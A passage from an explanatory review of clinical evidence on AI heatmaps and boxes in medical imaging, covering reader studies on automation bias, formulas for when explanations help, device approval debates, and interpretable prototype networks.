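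Heatmaps are most useful for searching an X-ray when they highlight only a few areas. One doctor in Singapore found the heatmap useful for focusing attention, but another described "scratching my head" when the whole map lit up. The clinic had lowered the software's threshold to avoid missing disease, and over about ten weeks the software classed 410 of 587 X-rays as abnormal. The doctors also pointed out that the software can't compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so it highlights a patch of pneumonia even if the patch is shrinking.

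The clinician must also be able to judge the highlighted tissue. Doctors in Singapore who were confident reading chest X-rays tended to find the software more valuable, while less confident ones preferred to wait for the radiologist. Checking also takes time. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists seemed to double-check both the areas an overlay marked as likely tumour and those it did not, which slowed them down.

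Clinicians don't always separate a search aid from an explanation. One Thai radiologist said the heatmap boosted his confidence because he could see what the software had seen. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast lesions, three of the four radiologists valued the heatmap as a check on the algorithm's quality. The radiologists reported revising their initial decision when the map looked plausible and the algorithm was 70 to 80 per cent certain. They treated a plausible map as a sign that the prediction was right, but Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for wrong flags on chest X-rays were about as plausible as maps for correct ones.

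Experience with a product may be a better guide. The Thai radiologists had learned which findings their software handled badly and rechecked those more carefully. They mentioned repeated false alarms from nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads. A heatmap makes such errors easier to recognise by showing, for example, that the hot spot lies on a lead, though the radiologist still has to recognise the lead. It doesn't help when a false alarm lies on tissue that resembles disease.

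### Routine practice and laboratory tasks

Researchers know far less about heatmaps in routine practice than about how people rate them in experiments. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the studies it reviewed deal mostly with explainability and that comparatively few studies examine clinical trust.

Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists at work, but the tools they used had no heatmaps. The Singapore and Thai interviews concern products with heatmaps in daily use, but they rely on what clinicians remember and choose to report. Kuang and colleagues studied a single clinic soon after it introduced the software, and one doctor there estimated that he ordered about two chest X-rays a day while seeing forty or so patients. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed radiologists who read about 31 chest X-rays a day on average, but each described whichever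 product they had used. Those products were designed to detect or locate abnormalities, so some of their "heatmaps" may be detection marks in heatmap colours.

Laboratory tasks give researchers more control but differ from ordinary work. The intensive-care doctors in the pneumothorax study read sets of X-rays deliberately chosen to include a higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the wider study group, which could make readers more willing to believe a hot spot. Eye tracking can record behaviour that interviews miss. A pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found changes in radiologists' reading time, gaze path and coverage of the lungs when a chest X-ray display included computer-aided detection.

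A hospital could collect similar evidence from its own viewer by logging when a radiologist switches the heatmap on and whether the draft report changes afterwards. The log would show whether radiologists follow the software's advice, but the hospital would need the patients' eventual diagnoses to know whether they were right to follow it.

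## Do heatmaps lead clinicians to better or worse diagnoses?

In most controlled experiments, heatmaps have changed clinicians' accuracy only slightly. They may help a little when the software is right, but they have not reliably prevented clinicians' errors when it is wrong. The main exception is a small 2026 mammography study, in which radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw a heatmap. Boxes around suspected disease have a clearer benefit, though most of the evidence comes from cases in which the software was right.

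### Separating right advice from wrong

An ordinary reader study, like those in Lunit's submissions to the FDA, compares readers' accuracy with and without the whole product. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to vary whether the AI is right and, separately, whether readers see the explanation. This gives four groups of readings, or cells, each with its own accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows why all four matter. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and readers make the following numbers of correct diagnoses with each of three displays.

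| Display | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Heatmap A | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Heatmap B | 72 | 14 | 86 |

Heatmap A makes readers agree with the software more often, whether the software is right or wrong. Readers therefore catch fewer of the software's errors, but the total stays at 82, so an ordinary reader study would find no effect. Heatmap B works as a safeguard against those errors.

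Write $g$ for the percentage points of accuracy that an explanation adds when the AI is right, $h$ for the points it costs when the AI is wrong, and $p$ for the share of cases in which the AI is right. The overall change is $pg - (1-p)h$, so the explanation helps on balance when

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

For heatmap A, $g$ is 5 and $h$ is 20, so the break-even point is 20/25, or 80 per cent. This software is also right 80 per cent of the time, so the total doesn't change.

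Researchers also need some readings without AI, to learn whether readers would have diagnosed a case correctly on their own. Few of the experiments below include all these comparisons.

### Heatmaps on retinal photographs

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The doctors worked without help, with the algorithm's predicted grades, or with those grades and an integrated gradients heatmap.

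The predicted grades made the doctors more accurate. With heatmaps as well, they were more accurate for patients who had the disease (P < 0.001) but less accurate for those who didn't (P = 0.006).

Most of the benefit came from the grades. For moderate or worse disease, average sensitivity was 79.4 per cent without help, 87.5 per cent with grades and 88.7 per cent with heatmaps added. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom readers correctly clear, fell from 96.6 per cent without help to 96.1 per cent with grades and 95.5 per cent with heatmaps added. If these averages are accurate, a clinic screening 1,000 people, of whom 100 have moderate or worse disease, would find about one more patient and raise about five more false alarms by adding heatmaps to the grades. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither difference is certain.

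The errors on healthy eyes may occur because a rescaled heatmap has a hottest spot even on a healthy retina, and a doctor who looks for disease there may become convinced they see it.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the experiment, gives more detail on where heatmaps helped. For patients with the disease, nine readers chose the correct one of five grades 47.5 per cent of the time without help, 56.9 per cent with predicted grades, and 61.5 per cent with both predicted grades and heatmaps. The model alone was correct 57.5 per cent of the time. Heatmaps added most when the image was poor, when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment. In all these situations, the heatmap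 could help readers search the image.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest heatmap experiment and comes closest to the four-cell design. It included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

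Participants saw two patients without AI. For six more, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps. Each of the four cells is the accuracy without AI, 73.0 per cent, plus the reported change.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
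| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model's predictions lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The experiment therefore didn't show that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, but it can't rule out a useful amount of protection.

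The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and in a published example the colour lies over the bones, well outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Because these maps looked wrong, the model's errors should have been easier to spot than those in the tests of Chapagai and colleagues, where wrong predictions mostly had sensible-looking maps. Many readers still didn't draw the right conclusion. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate.

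The participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a pneumonia heatmap centred on the collarbones. The two rows of the table also don't correspond exactly to right and wrong predictions, because a standard model makes some mistakes and a biased one is sometimes right by chance.

The figures still give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. With heatmaps, advice from the standard model raises diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points and advice from the biased model lowers it by 9.1, so AI advice is better than none only if the model behaves like the standard one in more than 67 per cent of cases. Without heatmaps, the threshold is 80 per cent. The gap between the thresholds depends partly on the heatmap effect of 2.3 points, which may be due to chance.

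### Radiographers who could change their minds

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested software that was wrong much more often. It classified X-rays of the arm and hand as normal or abnormal and was right on 12 of 21 examinations. In one case it missed an abnormality while displaying 99.3 per cent confidence. The 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. For each image, they gave their own answer, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again. Finally, they saw the software's diagnosis and gave an answer for the whole examination.

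| Examinations | Own reading | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormal | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Normal | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Heatmaps alone did not improve accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The drop on abnormal examinations was significant (P = 0.015) and came mostly from students, whose accuracy fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4 to 64.5 per cent. Students said the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5 per cent of responses, compared with 14.3 per cent for radiographers.

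The jump in the last column is harder to interpret because participants judged single images in the first two steps and a whole examination in the last. A fracture may be visible in only one view, so someone who rightly saw nothing in another view may have been marked wrong. That might also explain why accuracy started so low. Another likely reason is that 40 of the participants took the test on a mobile phone.

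Experts reacted very differently in the earlier experiment by Rainey and colleagues, in which 12 reporting radiographers almost never said they would change a diagnosis. On images they considered abnormal, they entirely rejected the heatmap's location 45.8 per cent of the time and fully agreed with it 22.2 per cent of the time. Heatmaps this unconvincing are unlikely to mislead or help experts.

### Annotations and boxes on chest X-rays

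Experiments with boxes have produced larger gains. The simplest, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), used only correct advice. Its 222 physicians received written findings and a diagnosis for each chest X-ray, with or without an annotation showing where the condition was. The annotation raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians (P = 0.042). Radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant (P = 0.12), though annotations seemed to help them substantially on the hardest case.

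Because the advice was always right, anything that made physicians more likely to accept it would have looked like an improvement. Heatmap A in the invented example would also have passed this test. The analysis left out the only normal X-ray because there was nothing on it to annotate. Patients without disease are the group in which Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps reduced accuracy.

In a 2024 experiment, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, suggestions from a simulated AI assistant, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the assistant's diagnosis, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Each physician read eight cases, and the researchers made the advice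 wrong in two of them.

| Advice | Box | Comparison image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 points |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

Putting the two differences into the formula gives the accuracy above which boxes are better on balance:

$$p > \frac{2.5}{7.5 + 2.5} = 0.25.$$

So the boxes were the better choice if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. In the experiment it was right 75 per cent of the time, which gives a net gain of 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5, or 5 points.

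The gain with right advice was statistically significant (P < 0.001 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), but the loss with wrong advice was not (P = 0.39). With only 429 readings of wrong advice, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 5.7. If the loss were 10.7 points, the break-even point would rise to 59 per cent.

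The relevant accuracy is the AI's accuracy on the cases where the explanation appears. If a product shows a heatmap only when it flags a disease, $p$ is the share of flags that are right. For the networks of Chapagai and colleagues, that share was between 34 and 53 per cent, which is above 25 per cent but below 59. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether a box is better than no explanation.

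A less reassuring result from the same experiment is that boxes made physicians significantly quicker to bring their diagnosis into line with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The team called this speed simple trust. With a box, physicians spent about 19 seconds considering right advice and about 20 seconds considering wrong advice. They didn't rate the boxed advice as significantly more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

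### When the software draws no mark

Boxes can affect how radiologists read an image even where the software hasn't drawn one. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The team analysed results from five radiologists.

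| Session | Missed, on 4 cancers that the AI called normal | Needless follow-up, on 8 cancer-free X-rays that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, box on abnormal results | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results misled these radiologists badly in every session, but boxes seemed to reduce the effect. The radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than without (P = 0.04), even though the software drew no box on the cancers it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without boxes.

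There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, five radiologists each read four cancers per session, which gives only 20 readings, so the difference between 33.0 and 20.7 per cent amounts to two or three readings. Second, the session with boxes always came last. By then, the radiologists had seen the same 90 X-rays three times and had more experience of AI results that looked wrong.

In a 2026 eye-tracking study of mammography, however, radiologists' median sensitivity was 39 per cent when the AI missed a cancer, compared with 71 per cent without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI gave false negatives on 14 of the 60 test mammograms and false positives on 14. The AI used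 detection marks, not heatmaps, but a heatmap could have the same effect if readers treat its cool areas as safe. Better marks would not solve this problem, because radiologists can't evaluate an explanation for a cancer that the software didn't report.

### Heatmaps and wrong advice on mammograms

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps is also about mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, published in European Radiology in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases: without help, with the AI's recommendation, and with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The AI recommended a category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling the radiologists, the team moved 30 per cent of the recommendations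 one category up or down.

For half of these altered cases, radiologists saw the advice first, and the team measured automation bias by counting how often the radiologists followed it. For the other half, radiologists gave their own reading first, and the team counted how often the radiologists changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice.

| Order | Recommendation only | Recommendation and heatmap |
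|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Own reading first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both reductions were statistically significant. The least experienced radiologists improved most when the advice came first. Their rate of following wrong advice fell from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent with a heatmap. The most experienced group followed wrong advice in 30.0 per cent of cases without a heatmap and in about one in six with one. Each group had only two radiologists, so the differences between groups are very uncertain.

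Heatmaps would be a valuable safeguard if they worked this well on real errors, but that is doubtful because the team created the errors by changing recommendations by hand, which doesn't alter what the network computed. If the radiologists saw the network's original heatmap beside the altered category, the map could contradict the advice. For example, they might have seen a "suspicious" category beside a map with no clear focus. When a network makes its own mistake, the wrong answer and the map come from the same computation and will usually agree. That could explain why heatmaps worked here even though enrichment couldn't identify wrong flags in the three-site test.

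The order of the phases may also have affected the results, because the heatmap phase followed the phase with advice alone. By then the radiologists had already seen dozens of odd recommendations and may have grown more sceptical. The statistical summary is also puzzling. The raw counts for automation bias give an odds ratio of 0.38, but the published adjusted ratio is 0.56, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.71. That interval is narrower than 180 readings per condition would normally support, so the model probably used other readings as well.

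On the unaltered cases, accuracy rose from 86.2 per cent without help to 90.1 per cent with the recommendation and heatmap together. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the heatmap. Pesapane and colleagues present the study as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. Half of the women in the sample had cancer, a far higher share than in screening.

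### Why the results differ

| Study | What readers saw | Share of wrong advice | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | Half of the predictions came from a biased model | +1.5 points (standard model) | +2.3 points, not significant (biased model) |
| Rainey and colleagues, 2025 | Heatmap | 43% | None | −3.5 points, not significant |
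| Pesapane and colleagues, in AuntMinnieEurope | Heatmap | 30% | Not separated from the advice | Readers followed wrong advice half as often |
| Gaube and colleagues | Annotation | None | +5.7 points for non-radiologists; +3.4 for radiologists, not significant | Not tested |
| Prinster and colleagues, in RSNA | Box, against a comparison image | 25% | +7.5 points | −2.5 points, not significant |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Box | 13% | Readers followed up more cancers | Fewer misses; change in false alarms not significant |

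The kind of mark probably accounts for some of the difference. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, radiologists drew the boxes by hand to resemble the output of a good system. Computed heatmaps are often less accurate, as the 2022 comparison with radiologists showed. Results with hand-drawn boxes therefore show what a nearly ideal explanation could achieve, and hospitals shouldn't expect the same from a Grad-CAM overlay.

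Marks on an image seem to affect less expert readers more, for better or worse. Non-radiologists gained more from correct annotations, and students lost more accuracy than qualified radiographers after seeing heatmaps on abnormal X-rays. Prinster and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the confidence the software displayed. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists benefited from boxes only at high confidence, and radiologists only at low confidence. The team suggests that non-radiologists were especially swayed by a box shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence advice accompanied only by a comparison image.

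The AI's error rate determines, through the formula, how much weight each column of the table deserves. It can also change how readers behave, since those who keep seeing errors may start checking more carefully. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study saw wrong advice in nearly a third of cases, far more than they would from a good commercial product. A radiologist whose software has been right for weeks may look at the heatmap much less critically.

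The errors also differed in kind. A recommendation one category too high is the sort of small disagreement colleagues have. Calling an X-ray with lung cancer normal is a serious mistake, and a model that diagnoses pneumonia from age is wrong in a way few clinicians expect. There is no reason to think one heatmap would help equally with all of these errors.

### Do heatmaps help or give false assurance?

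Supporters of heatmaps can point out that none of the experiments that analyzed right and wrong advice separately found a statistically significant loss of accuracy when wrong advice came with an explanation. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, heatmaps raised accuracy slightly with both models. If the software is usually right, even a small gain on correct advice adds up over thousands of patients. The retinal study also suggests that heatmaps can help doctors find signs they would otherwise miss.

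The case for heatmaps lacks a large experiment in which readers caught more of a model's own errors because of a heatmap. The mammography study had only six readers, and its errors were planted. There is also little evidence that a heatmap adds much to a well-presented score. In the retinal study, showing heatmaps with grades was no more effective than showing grades alone for most cases.

Critics argue that a heatmap makes an answer look as if someone has checked it. The best evidence for this is that physicians accepted advice faster when it came with a box on the image, whether the advice was right or wrong. Clinicians also diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmap highlighted bones, which shows how little attention some readers pay to what an explanation contains. On this view, the heatmap's effect depends mostly on its presence, and a company could produce the same effect with a map unrelated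 to the model.

To show that heatmaps give readers false assurance, rather than just fail to protect them, a study would have to find that clinicians accept more wrong answers with a heatmap than when they see the same answers alone. Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison and found a slight difference in the opposite direction. The study behind the speed result used boxes instead of heatmaps and had no group without an explanation. The drop in accuracy that Rainey and colleagues found is the closest evidence, but it wasn't significant when the advice was wrong. Their study also had no second group that answered twice without a heatmap, which would have shown how much answers change on a second look.

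The wrong advice itself caused most of the damage in these experiments. RSNA (2023) reports that in a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, suggestions of the wrong BI-RADS category sharply reduced the accuracy of mammogram readers at every level of experience. Removing the heatmap from a product would not fix this problem.

Both sides would learn most from an experiment in which researchers show radiologists a real model's errors and randomly decide, for each case, whether to include the model's own heatmap. Some cases could instead include a heatmap from a different patient or a scrambled network. If radiologists did as well with these as with the real heatmaps, the content of the heatmap would not matter. Such a study would be expensive because radiologists would need to see errors about as rarely as they do at work. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each radiologist has to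 read 400 cases to see 20 errors.

### Remedies tested on readers

The remedy researchers propose most often is for clinicians to record their own reading before seeing the AI's, but this has done little in the tests so far. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists who gave their own reading first adopted wrong advice in 33.9 per cent of cases, against 36.1 per cent for those who saw the advice first, a difference of four readings out of 180. Rainey and colleagues' participants also answered before seeing any feedback, and their accuracy still fell when the AI was wrong. Even so, a recorded first reading lets a hospital see afterwards when the software led a radiologist to change a correct answer.

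Radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment ordered slightly less needless follow-up when they believed that the AI's result would be deleted instead of kept in the patient's file. They ordered it on 80.5 per cent of the false alarms instead of 86.0 per cent (P = 0.03), or about two fewer readings out of 40. The reduction in missed cancers was not significant. The radiologists may have found it safer to agree with a result that a lawyer could later find. Dratsch suggested in RSNA that readers will resist automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions, but a permanent record of every disagreement also makes them accountable and may push them towards agreeing. Deleting the results, however, would remove evidence that a hospital needs to investigate errors.

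Dratsch also suggests displaying the software's confidence. Prinster and colleagues displayed a confidence figure between 65 and 94 per cent and found no clear overall effect on how useful physicians considered the advice or how confident they felt. But they chose the figure at random, so it carried no information about whether the advice was right. A figure that falls when the software is likely to be wrong might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

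Two retinal screening teams have changed the explanation itself. The system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* computes an integrated gradients map only when it predicts disease, and marks the hot spots with circles on the photograph. This avoids drawing attention to healthy tissue in patients the software clears, but healthy patients it wrongly flags still get circles. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists saw up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to the model's score, with a warning that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. Neither study isolates the effect of hiding maps or warning readers, because neither had a comparison group that saw the same marks without that change.

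The most direct way to reduce the number of cancers the software misses is to lower its threshold. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on eye tracking in mammography, recommends setting thresholds with these misses in mind. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that the clinic in Singapore accepted when it lowered its own.

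## Should device approval rest on explanations or on tested performance?

No regulator currently requires a heatmap, and researchers disagree about whether explanations should count towards approval. Some want regulators to judge a device only by how well it performs when clinicians use it. Defenders of explanations reply that a performance test can miss a flaw in the training images if the test images have the same flaw. Other researchers want developers to build models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque networks.

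### A device that passes its test

A hypothetical product flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays but has learned to use chest tubes as a shortcut. Its manufacturer runs a reader study with X-rays from several hospitals. Of the 200 X-rays that show a pneumothorax, 140 are of patients who already have a chest tube. The software alone flags 133 of those 140, but only 30 of the 60 without a tube. The radiologists' results look good, and the software's overall sensitivity of 81.5 per cent hardly varies between sites because every hospital uses chest tubes.

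| Patients with a pneumothorax | Found without the software | Found with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Tube in place (140) | 112 (80%) | 126 (90%) |
| No tube yet (60) | 45 (75%) | 42 (70%) |
| All (200) | 157 (78.5%) | 168 (84%) |

If false alarms stay the same, the device passes. But the radiologists do worse on patients without a tube, because they take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Write $q$ for the share of pneumothorax patients who already have a tube. The change in the radiologists' sensitivity, in percentage points, is

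$$10q - 5(1-q) = 15q - 5,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above one third. In the study, $q$ was 0.7. In an emergency department, where almost nobody has a tube yet, $q$ is close to 0, and the software leads radiologists to miss about one more pneumothorax in every 20.

### Approving software like a medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made one of the best-known cases against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. According to MIT News, they mainly argue that current techniques can describe broadly how a system works, but that their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. Clinicians need explanations of individual decisions because each decision concerns one patient.

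Readers make the problem worse by supplying the missing reason themselves. If a hot spot covers both the chest tube and the air beside it, a radiologist will probably assume that the software detected the air. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They describe an explanation as the output of a second algorithm fitted to the model's predictions. That is true of LIME but not of Grad-CAM, which takes its numbers from the network itself. Their objection still applies to Grad-CAM in a weaker form, because even when the numbers are correct, the reader can't tell from them what the network detected at the hot spot.

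Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts scrutinise and use it. On this view, a device likewise needs good evidence that it works, but not an explanation of each output. Requiring explanations could harm patients if it excluded complex models that are more accurate.

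Holding AI devices to the standard for drugs would require more evidence from manufacturers than current practice does. Babic and colleagues note that the 510(k) route usually requires no clinical trial, and they want well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Software's performance also depends more on where it is used than a drug's does. In a letter opposing Harrison.ai's petition, RSNA (2026) told the FDA that many radiology practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

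Supporters of testing also disagree about what to test. Babic and colleagues want to know how a device performs when used by its intended users. The American College of Radiology (2026), commenting on the same petition, suggested that reader studies may matter less if only people qualified to read images unaided can use the device, and that the FDA could then rely on the software's standalone accuracy. But the radiologists in the invented example are qualified and still miss more cases when the software flags nothing, an effect that a test of the software alone would not measure.

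A trial that enrolled emergency department patients before treatment would reveal that the device relies on chest tubes. Splitting the existing results by whether the patient had a tube would also reveal this, with almost no extra work. Testing the device at more hospitals of the same kind would not. Performance testing can therefore catch this fault, but only if someone chooses to include untreated patients or suspects that the tube affects the results.

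### Explanations as hypotheses

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that high scores on a validation set don't prove that a model has learned the biology of a disease. Contrary to the usual view, they consider a Grad-CAM heatmap a measurement rather than an explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis, stated in words, that predicts what the model will do. For example, "this model recognises meadows and deserts" explains why a classifier of cows and camels fails on a cow in the desert, and anyone can test that hypothesis with new pictures.

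Researchers tested a published explanation of a model that estimates risk from images of colorectal cancer tissue. The explanation was that aggressive tumour features raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers moved a small window across the tissue so that it gradually took in one feature at a time. As predicted, the score rose consistently for tumour cells mixed with fat. But it also rose often for healthy glands and sometimes for immune cells, so the explanation was partly wrong.

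They also gave the explanation to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and asked it to predict whether the risk model would score each of 132 tissue patches high or low. Its AUROC was 0.62. GPT-4o did equally well with a one-line explanation that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, its AUROC was 0.79 with the full explanation and 0.77 with the one-line version. The test can identify a nonsensical explanation, but in this small trial it couldn't distinguish a detailed explanation from a crude one.

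Developers could use this approach on the chest-tube device before it goes on sale. If the heatmaps were faithful, developers who looked through many of them would probably notice that the maps highlighted the tubes. They could then digitally remove the tubes and see whether the score fell. If the software relied on the general look of X-rays from portable machines, the maps would probably show nothing useful. DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts in their COVID-19 models through a similar sequence of heatmaps and image edits.

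### Grounds that a clinician can contest

Another argument for explanations is that a radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, and can hardly defend or dispute a probability given without reasons. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* distinguishes outputs that a physician can check by eye, such as an outline of the heart, from diagnoses and prognoses, which the physician can't. The first kind needs little explanation. For the second, according to the guide, clinicians are likely to fall back on their own expertise if they can't understand how the software reached its conclusion.

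Babic and colleagues answer that an explanation which only approximates the model can hide the cause of a mistake. They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software estimated kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer a transparent model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a procedure that is open in advance.

The right to contest an output would do little for the patients the chest-tube device harms. The software misses patients without tubes, and when it raises no flag, it typically displays no map to dispute. A radiologist may well object to a hot spot on a tube, but the flag on that patient is usually correct. The right to contest would help the missed patients only indirectly, if radiologists noticed the repeated hot spots on tubes and reported them.

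### Models built to be interpretable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with much of the criticism of explanations but draws a different conclusion. Like Selvaraju and colleagues, she points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, so the one for the correct label doesn't show why the network preferred that label.

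Her solution is to build models whose reasoning people can follow. For images, this can mean a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, applied the idea to the edges of breast masses, which help radiologists judge whether a mass is cancer. Their network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and measures the squared distance $d$ between the features of each cell and those of each prototype. The similarity is

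$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A close match with $d = 0.1$ scores about 2.4, and a poor one with $d = 9$ scores about 0.1. The network averages the nine best matches for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of edge. Those scores in turn determine the estimated chance of cancer. The display can show which prototype matched and where, and these similarities are the numbers that the network actually uses.

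An interpretable design helped Barnett and colleagues find and reduce a shortcut, although it did not prevent it. Their first attempt, a standard prototype network, did well on validation images but relied on regions unrelated to the edge of the mass. The developers could see this and added a penalty for matches outside the areas a radiologist had marked, using detailed markings on only 30 images. The corrected network classified edges with 83 per cent accuracy on 78 test images. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the corrected network's AUROC equalled or exceeded that of an ordinary network, which drew on regions outside the mass. With so few test images, however, a modest loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

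Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable. However, *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, a review of 67 studies of medical imaging, found that interpretable models consistently scored 5 to 7 per cent lower in AUROC. Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful measurements, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

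Prototype networks may not escape the fidelity problem either, because the network compares lists of internal features while the user sees patches of an image. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts can make a prototype network produce matches that make no sense to a person. *Keep the Faith* (2023) examined a prototype network trained to detect pneumonia. The display located each prototype in a small patch, but an approximation of Shapley values indicated that the prototypes drew on most of the image. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explicit explanations based on image parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

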